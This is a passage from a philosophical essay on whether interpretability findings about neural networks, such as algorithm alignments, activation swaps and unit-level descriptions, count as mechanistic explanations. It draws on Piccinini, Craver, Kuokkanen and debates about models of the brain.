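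The paper also limits the claim to analyses by boxes and arrows. Explanations that cite beliefs and desires account for actions, such as waving, rather than capacities. Task analyses attribute the simpler capacities to the whole system, while mechanistic explanations attribute them to its parts. Piccinini and Craver could reply that some part must still carry out each step, but the paper denies that this makes the two kinds of explanation the same.

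The paper suggests finding out what psychologists intend by checking whether they replace functional terms with neural ones as neuroscience advances. The philosopher Catherine Stinson had described cases in research on attention and memory where this did not happen.

Better access to a system can't close the logical gap between "should" and "do", but it does make intentions easier to establish. A researcher who publishes only the three-step algorithm may or may not be talking about parts. Once she aligns B1 with H1 and H2, she has named the structure she means, and her explanation is a sketch by the paper's own criteria. An alignment therefore settles the descriptive question for that explanation, but not for every algorithm attributed to a network.

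### Whether tasks set functional analysis apart

Rumana defends a narrower version of the sketch argument. She concedes that psychologists can explain a general type of behaviour without describing structure, because different structures may produce it, and that function is enough for some questions about a single case, such as why Sternberg's participants took one length of time rather than another. But she argues that a full explanation of one individual's behaviour on one occasion has to include everything that made a difference to it, which means both structure and function.

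Her own objection concerns tasks. In Sternberg's experiment, which lever was correct depended on things that were not part of the mechanism inside the participant. Marks on paper stood for digits, the digits stood for numbers, and the test number either belonged to the list or didn't. The instructions then determined which lever to pull for yes.

On Rumana's account, a functional analysis explains how someone's responses come to meet the conditions for being correct. It does so by matching the structure of the task to the structure of the mechanism. The participant registers the digits, which numbers they stand for, and whether the test number is on the list. The mechanism can contain more steps than the task does. For example, Sternberg concluded that people search the whole list, which the task doesn't require.

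Rumana argues that if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, functional analysis covers something that mechanistic explanation doesn't. If a task is only what a mechanism does, or what it has the function of doing, she thinks we should accept the restricted sketch argument. In a related paper on how mechanisms fit tasks, she argues that a complete explanation of successful performance has to cover both the mechanism and the task.

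Being able to inspect every unit weakens her objection less than it weakens the others. Nothing in the small network's weights makes Y = 0 mean yes. If the experimenters had decided that 0 meant no, the same network would have given the same outputs, and all sixteen answers would have been wrong. Even with a complete list of its activations, we couldn't tell which convention they had chosen.

The alignment maps Y = 0 to C = 1, so it includes this convention and with it a small amount of information about the task as well as the network. Piccinini and Craver can still claim that the rest of the alignment is mechanistic. The units and weights explain why Y is 0 on a given input, and the task matters only for explaining why 0 is the right answer.

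### How writers on neural networks classify the work

In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable artificial intelligence), Rabiza applies the mechanists' account to neural networks. He describes three steps that scientists use to discover mechanisms. They break a system down into parts or functions (decomposition), work out which part performs which function (localization), and put the findings together in a model of the whole (recomposition).

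His example is a 2021 study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied units in its fifth convolutional layer that respond to curves. They sorted the units of the first five layers into families and traced the weights between them. They found that early units detect simple patterns, which later units combine into lines and finally into curves. They then built a new network from scratch to implement the algorithm they had inferred.

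The equality algorithm supplies a functional decomposition, and the alignment adds localization. The alignment isn't enough to rebuild the network, because it gives no weights and no second row. An engineer who had only the alignment could build a network that fits it, but that network might not make the original's mistake on 200, 0, 1, 0. Rabiza treats recomposition as optional, however, so an alignment without it can still be a mechanistic finding.

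Rabiza assumes that units count as parts because they are mathematical abstractions of something in the hardware, and he defers a fuller defence. He notes that mechanistic explanations stop at whatever components a field treats as unproblematic. If that field is interpretability research, an account of the small network can reasonably stop at units and weights.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose defining mechanistic interpretability as a field whose explanations of neural networks are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation concerns the network rather than the larger system around it. An ontic explanation refers to things that are really in the network. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the causes step by step from input to output, and a falsifiable one makes predictions that could fail.

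The alignment of the small network is clearly model-level, and it is also ontic because anyone can record the units H1 and H2. An alignment that relies on a translation is ontic only if the new variables describe something the network uses, rather than something the researcher constructed. In M*, the circuit with an idle comparison, it would be hard to argue that B1 refers to a working part.

The causal-mechanistic criterion is the hardest for an alignment to meet. The small network's alignment shows that changing the inputs changes the pairs, and that changing the pairs changes the answer. But it omits four units in the causal chain from the pairs to the answer. The alignment meets the criterion if each step can be coarse, but if the explanation has to follow every link, only the third stage meets the criterion.

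An alignment is falsifiable if the researcher fixes it before testing it. It then predicts an answer for each swap, and the alignment of B1 with G3 failed on 96 of 256 swaps. The claim that *some* translation makes the algorithm fit is much harder to refute, because of Sutter and colleagues' theorem about unrestricted translations. A particular translation can still fail on new cases, as the maps for the random Pythia model did when the names changed.

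## Whether a computational description is itself a level of mechanism

The fullest explanation of the small equality network so far stops at its units and weights. Someone who counts only physical things as structure could object that this doesn't yet describe a mechanism, since the units are numbers in a program and many different chips could hold the same numbers. But Gualtiero Piccinini argues in his theory of computation that a description can omit the hardware and still describe a mechanism.

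### Computing systems as mechanisms

In *Physical Computation* (2015) and *Neurocognitive Mechanisms* (2020), Piccinini defines a computing system as a mechanism with the function of manipulating medium-independent vehicles according to a rule. Kuokkanen (2022), in *Vertical-horizontal distinction in resolving the abstraction, hierarchy, and generality problems*, explains these terms. A vehicle is a variable or one of its values. It is medium-independent if it can be made of any material that allows the right number of distinct states. For example, a bit needs two stable states that the system can distinguish, which transistors, vacuum tubes and domino blocks can all provide. A rule pairs inputs, and sometimes internal states, with outputs, and the system can follow it without storing a copy of it.

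"Function" here means what something is for. A coffee maker is for making coffee, but the mechanism that moves the continents isn't for anything. According to Kuokkanen's *No computation without implementation?* (2022), Piccinini takes functions to be stable contributions to the goals of organisms, such as survival. It isn't the function of a rock warming in the sun to process vehicles, so the rock doesn't compute, however someone labels its states.

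Piccinini breaks a computer down into processors and memory, then into registers and circuits, and finally into logic gates, the smallest components that compute. A gate on an ordinary chip consists of transistors, but a single transistor doesn't compute, so an explanation of how the gate works is mechanistic but not computational.

Suppose an engineer builds the equality algorithm from three XNOR gates. Each gate takes up part of the circuit's space, acts for part of the time the circuit does, and contributes to the answer. It therefore meets Craver's conditions for a lower level of mechanism, even though the term "XNOR gate" doesn't specify whether the gate is made of transistors or dominoes.

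Geiger, Harding and Icard require only a matching causal structure, whatever the system is for. They assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and they cite Piccinini as someone who denies this. But he counts computational explanations as mechanistic, and mechanistic explanations usually trace causes, so this description of him needs qualification. He differs from them more clearly in requiring a function as well as a causal structure. If pools and channels on a hillside happened to pass water around in the pattern of the thirteen-unit network, the hillside would implement the equality algorithm on the causal account but compute nothing on Piccinini's.

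Piccinini's requirement also helps with M*, the circuit with the idle comparison. D1 contributes nothing to the answer, so it plausibly has no function in the circuit. No other part has the function of comparing the first pair and passing on the result. Piccinini could therefore hold that M* computes the right answers without running the three-step algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to say that M* does run it.

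### Leaving out detail

Philosophers often call numbers abstract, meaning that numbers are outside space and time and have no effects. Hutto and colleagues objected in 2019 that a physical system can't process anything abstract in this sense. Kuokkanen replies that Piccinini uses "abstract" for descriptions that omit detail. The term "logic gate" omits the size and colour of the transistors, but it refers to a physical thing with physical effects.

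Kersten raised the further worry in 2020 that if abstraction is only a feature of descriptions, there may be no fact about which systems compute. *Mechanistic Abstraction* (Boone and Piccinini, 2016) draws a distinction that helps address this worry. People sometimes omit detail because they don't know it or want a simpler model, but some abstractions also identify the components, causal powers and organization that produce a phenomenon across many cases. Researchers can find these abstractions by comparing cases, for example by looking for what is common to how rats find their way in several different tasks. In the small network, "H1 and H2 are unequal" is an abstraction of this objective kind, because it states what (1, 0) and (0, 1) have in common, and the rest of the network responds to exactly that property.

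Kuokkanen distinguishes vertical from horizontal abstraction. Vertical abstraction omits levels of mechanism, as when someone says "a Dell laptop" instead of listing its components. Horizontal abstraction omits detail within one level, as when someone says that a transistor is on without mentioning its size. He argues that Piccinini's computational descriptions depend mainly on horizontal abstraction.

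His distinction can be applied to the three operations that turn the small network into its algorithm. Value merge is horizontal, because it combines (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value of the same pair of units. Marginalization also looks horizontal, because it drops the second hidden row, which is at no lower level of mechanism than the first.

Merging H1 and H2 into one variable is harder to classify. Kuokkanen considers a similar case, where two interacting components are treated as one. He says we shouldn't analyse the new component as a mechanism if it is only a label for an aggregate, but if it is a mechanism, it belongs one level above the two components. H1 and H2 are organized to compare two objects, so for that activity the merge goes up a level, from each unit to the pair.

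### The mapping requirement and efficient coding

In 2011, Kaplan and Craver proposed the model-to-mechanism-mapping requirement as a test of whether a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon. The model's variables must correspond to components, activities, properties or organizational features of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to causal relations in that mechanism. A model can meet this requirement and still omit much of the mechanism's detail.

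The three-step algorithm meets this requirement in the small network. B1 corresponds to a property of H1 and H2, and the dependence of C on B1 and B2 corresponds to the causal route from the two pairs to Y. In M*, B1 always has the same value as D1, but the dependence of C on B1 corresponds to no causal relation, because D1 has no effects. So the requirement excludes M* without a rule about which translations to allow. But a model can meet the requirement by describing properties of components, so meeting it doesn't show that each variable is itself a component.

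Mazviita Chirimuuta argued in 2014 that some computational models explain without meeting the requirement. Her main case is normalization, a calculation that divides each neuron's input by the sum of a constant and the total input to a group of neurons. If the constant is 2 and two neurons receive inputs of 4 and 2, their responses are 4/8 = 0.5 and 2/8 = 0.25. If a brighter light makes both inputs ten times larger, the responses are 40/62 and 20/62, or about 0.65 and 0.32. Both responses rise by only about 30%, and the first is still twice the second.

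Neuroscientists have found this pattern in several brain areas and species, where different biological processes seem to produce it. Chirimuuta concludes that the details of any one process do little to explain the pattern. She explains it by efficient coding. Neurons can fire only within a limited range of rates, and normalization makes good use of that range.

A defender of the mapping requirement can reply that it applies to explanations of how neurons perform this calculation, while efficient coding explains why they perform it. This reply keeps the requirement but narrows it, and it concedes Chirimuuta's point that some good explanations in neuroscience aren't mechanistic. The questions of why and how also arise for networks. Counting squares gives wrong answers once there are three kinds of object, so training on three kinds favours a network that compares pairs. That could explain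 why a network came to use the three-step algorithm, but the explanation doesn't involve any particular units, and no swap would test it.

### The argument from implementation

Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, accept that Piccinini's processors, circuits and gates are related as wholes and parts. They ask how each of these computing components fits together with its own hardware. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

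1. In a mechanistic explanation, the things that do the explaining are components of the thing they explain.
2. Physical states implement computational states by a mapping. For example, 0 to 5 volts might map to the digit 0, and 5 to 10 volts to the digit 1.
3. A voltage is not a part of the digit it implements.
4. So voltages don't mechanistically explain digits.

This conclusion makes it unclear how to explain a logic gate mechanistically once the computational analysis has ended. Transistors are parts of a physical circuit, but a gate described only in terms of digits doesn't obviously have transistors as parts. Larger components raise another problem. A register, for example, seems to have two explanations, one based on the logic gates that make it up and another based on the physical circuit that implements it.

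Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir consider two ways to arrange computational and physical properties into levels. A single hierarchy, in which every level contains both kinds of property, suits the view that computational explanations are mechanism sketches. Two hierarchies, one computational and one physical, with implementation connecting them, suit the view that functional analysis is independent of mechanistic explanation.

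Research on how animals learn from rewards uses an algorithm called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of how much each action is worth. After a reward, the algorithm calculates the difference between the reward and the estimate, then adds a fraction of that difference to the estimate. If a lever has an estimated value of 4 and gives a reward of 10, the difference is 6. With a fraction of one half, the new estimate is 7. Neuroscientists have linked the difference to dopamine neurons in the midbrain, and the estimates to neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain.

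Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir find that scientific practice fits both a single hierarchy of computational and physical properties and two separate ones. Researchers often search for neurons that track a detail of the algorithm, such as the fraction, before they have good evidence about which neurons carry out the larger calculation. That would be a strange way to decompose a single mechanism level by level, so it favours two hierarchies. But researchers also use findings about neurons to choose between algorithms, which suggests that the computational and physical properties belong in the same hierarchy.

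Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir are more definite that computational models are not merely partial descriptions of the hardware. In 2012, Tai and colleagues stimulated neurons in the striatum and found that this biased the subjects' choices. They interpreted the stimulation as mimicking a change in the value of an action. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir argue that nobody would need the algorithm to interpret this result if it only described part of the causal process that the experiment had already established.

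That conclusion seems too strong. A partial description can be useful even to someone who knows the rest. An experimenter who knows that H1 is 1 and H2 is 0 can notice that the two units are unequal and then predict that (0, 1) would have had the same effect. Kuokkanen points out that researchers also omit detail to isolate a phenomenon or to capture what many cases share.

### Wide levels

Kuokkanen accepts that implementation isn't a relation between part and whole. His own solution is a single hierarchy of "wide" levels, each ranging from a description with full physical detail to a computational description of the same thing.

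On this view, moving from a digit to a voltage adds detail without going down a level. An engineer goes down a level only when she moves from the circuit to its transistors. The argument's conclusion therefore rules out little. Voltages are the same states as digits, described in more detail, so they don't mechanistically explain the digits. But the transistors still explain what the circuit does, whether the engineer calls it a gate or a circuit. This fits the earlier verdict that the states of H1 and H2 realize B1, and Povich's claim that implementation details belong to the same mechanistic level as the role they fill.

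In *No computation without implementation?*, Kuokkanen raises the difficulty that ignoring a transistor's size and colour gives only a shorter physical description, such as "the voltage is high". Someone still has to decide that a high voltage counts as 1. He thinks this decision amounts to a mapping between physical and mathematical properties, so the single hierarchy may turn back into two.

A gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high is an AND gate if high counts as 1. If high counts as 0, the same device is an OR gate, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Kuokkanen is right that omitting physical detail can't settle which of these it is. But it does yield what the two descriptions share, which is the pattern of which input states lead to which output. An explanation of how the device works needs only this pattern. The same was true when relabelling turned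 the first two XNOR gates of the equality algorithm into XOR gates. Kuokkanen takes no position on whether a view of mathematics as the study of structure could close the gap he describes.

The hierarchies of abstraction and mechanism therefore need not be separate, as long as we don't expect the physical facts to determine the computational labels. A computational description can describe a level of mechanism, but only in relation to other components above or below it. An XNOR gate, for example, is one level below the circuit it helps make up and at a higher level of realization than the transistors and wires that together realize it.

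### Where a unit is

The low-level model of a network is also a computational description, so the same question applies to it. A unit is a variable in a program, and the same weights can run on many kinds of chip. The units and weights leave out details of the running chip, just as the algorithm leaves out details of the network.

The missing detail can affect the answer. On the input 200, 0, 1, 0, exact arithmetic gives Y = 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the network answers no. But with a common 16-bit number format, the only numbers a chip can store between 128 and 256 are multiples of 0.125. If it subtracts 198 first and 0.99 afterwards, Y is still about 0.01. If it adds 198 and 0.99 first, the total rounds to 199, Y is 0 and the answer changes to yes. The low-level model doesn't include the order of addition, so we can't use it to predict which answer a given chip will produce.

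An engineer could build the small network as thirteen separate circuits joined by wires. H1 would then be a physical part with a fixed place. On an ordinary chip, however, one arithmetic circuit might compute H1, then H2, and later G1, and the value of G1 might overwrite that of H1 in memory. On the next run, the value of H1 might be stored somewhere else. If Piccinini broke such a chip down into components, he would list its processors and registers rather than H1 and H2.

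But Craver's spatiotemporal condition concerns activities. On any particular run, the chip computes and stores H1's value at some place and time. Those events are part of the longer process that leads to the answer, and they contribute to it, so they meet the condition as it stands. We do have to give up the expectation that every component is a lasting object with its own location. Making a sauce, for example, is part of making dinner even if the cook then fries fish in the same pan.

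Swapping activations fits this reading because it intervenes on a physical process. When an experimenter's code copies a new value into H1, it changes the contents of some memory cells partway through a run.

The multiplications, addition and comparison with zero that produce H1's value are one level of mechanism below H1, because they are parts of computing it. The voltages that store the finished value realize H1 rather than being parts of computing it, so they are not a lower level of mechanism.

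This defence of units as parts works only if the chip carries out those events. An efficient program could compute Y directly from the sums *s* and *t* without computing G1 to G4. With exact arithmetic it would always give the same answers, but "G1 is 1" would not describe anything on the chip. A researcher who wanted to swap G1 would have to run a version of the program that stores it, and her result would apply to that version. So Rabiza's assumption that units are abstractions of something in the hardware is reasonable for programs that compute each unit's value, but not for every program with the same outputs.

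People also use "the network" to mean something that exists on many machines at once. In that sense, H1 has no location, and it is a part of the network only in the loose way that B1 is a part of the algorithm. The claim that H1 is a component must then be a general claim about what happens whenever a machine runs the network unit by unit.

Which parts matter also depends on the question. A faulty multiplier could disturb every unit whose value it helps to compute, so a technician looking for the fault would divide the chip into processors and memory. Someone asking why the network output "no" for the input 1, 0, 1, 1 would do better to divide the network into units. Craver's levels are local in this sense, because which parts count depends on what is being explained.

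### Networks as models of the brain

Neuroscientists also use neural networks as models to explain the brain. The ventral visual stream, a series of brain areas involved in recognizing objects, has become the main example. Researchers compare these areas with the layers of a network that classifies images and use linear regression to predict the firing of neurons from the network's activations.

Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins (2024) defend some of these networks as mechanistic models. They build on Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, but ask for an abstract description that is still detailed enough to run and produce the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They also hold that researchers should match a model to a brain by the standards they use to match one individual's brain to another's. No two brains have the same neurons in the same places, so it would be unreasonable to demand a neuron-by-neuron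 match from a model.

In a more cautious paper, *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Craver, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues don't decide whether deep neural networks (DNNs) explain vision, and they consider the question badly posed. They think researchers should say what they mean by explanation, which feature of vision they want to explain, and which features of the model they attribute to the brain. Nobody claims that a layer has as many units as the corresponding brain area has neurons. A modeller might claim that the brain processes images in a series of stages similar to the network's, without claiming that it learns the way the network was trained.

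A claim of this kind can be tested and can fail. Colaço and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Sexton and Love fed recorded brain activity into a network's layers. Activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when Sexton and Love mapped it to a late layer. This result counts against the claim that successive layers correspond to successive brain areas, but not against every use of networks to explain vision.

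The two papers disagree less than their titles and aims might suggest. Cao and Yamins propose a standard that a network could meet, and Colaço and colleagues accept that an abstract model can carry explanatory information without being a complete explanation. However, Colaço and colleagues say it is far from obvious how Cao and Yamins's abstract equivalence between model and brain works.

Neither paper is about whether units are parts of the network itself. H1 could be a component of a running network even if no brain contained anything like it, and a network could be a good model of the visual system even if its units were only variables in a program. But the advice to say which features of a model one attributes to the system also applies to the equality algorithm. A researcher who has made the swaps can attribute the two comparisons to the small network, but not the order in which the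 algorithm lists them.
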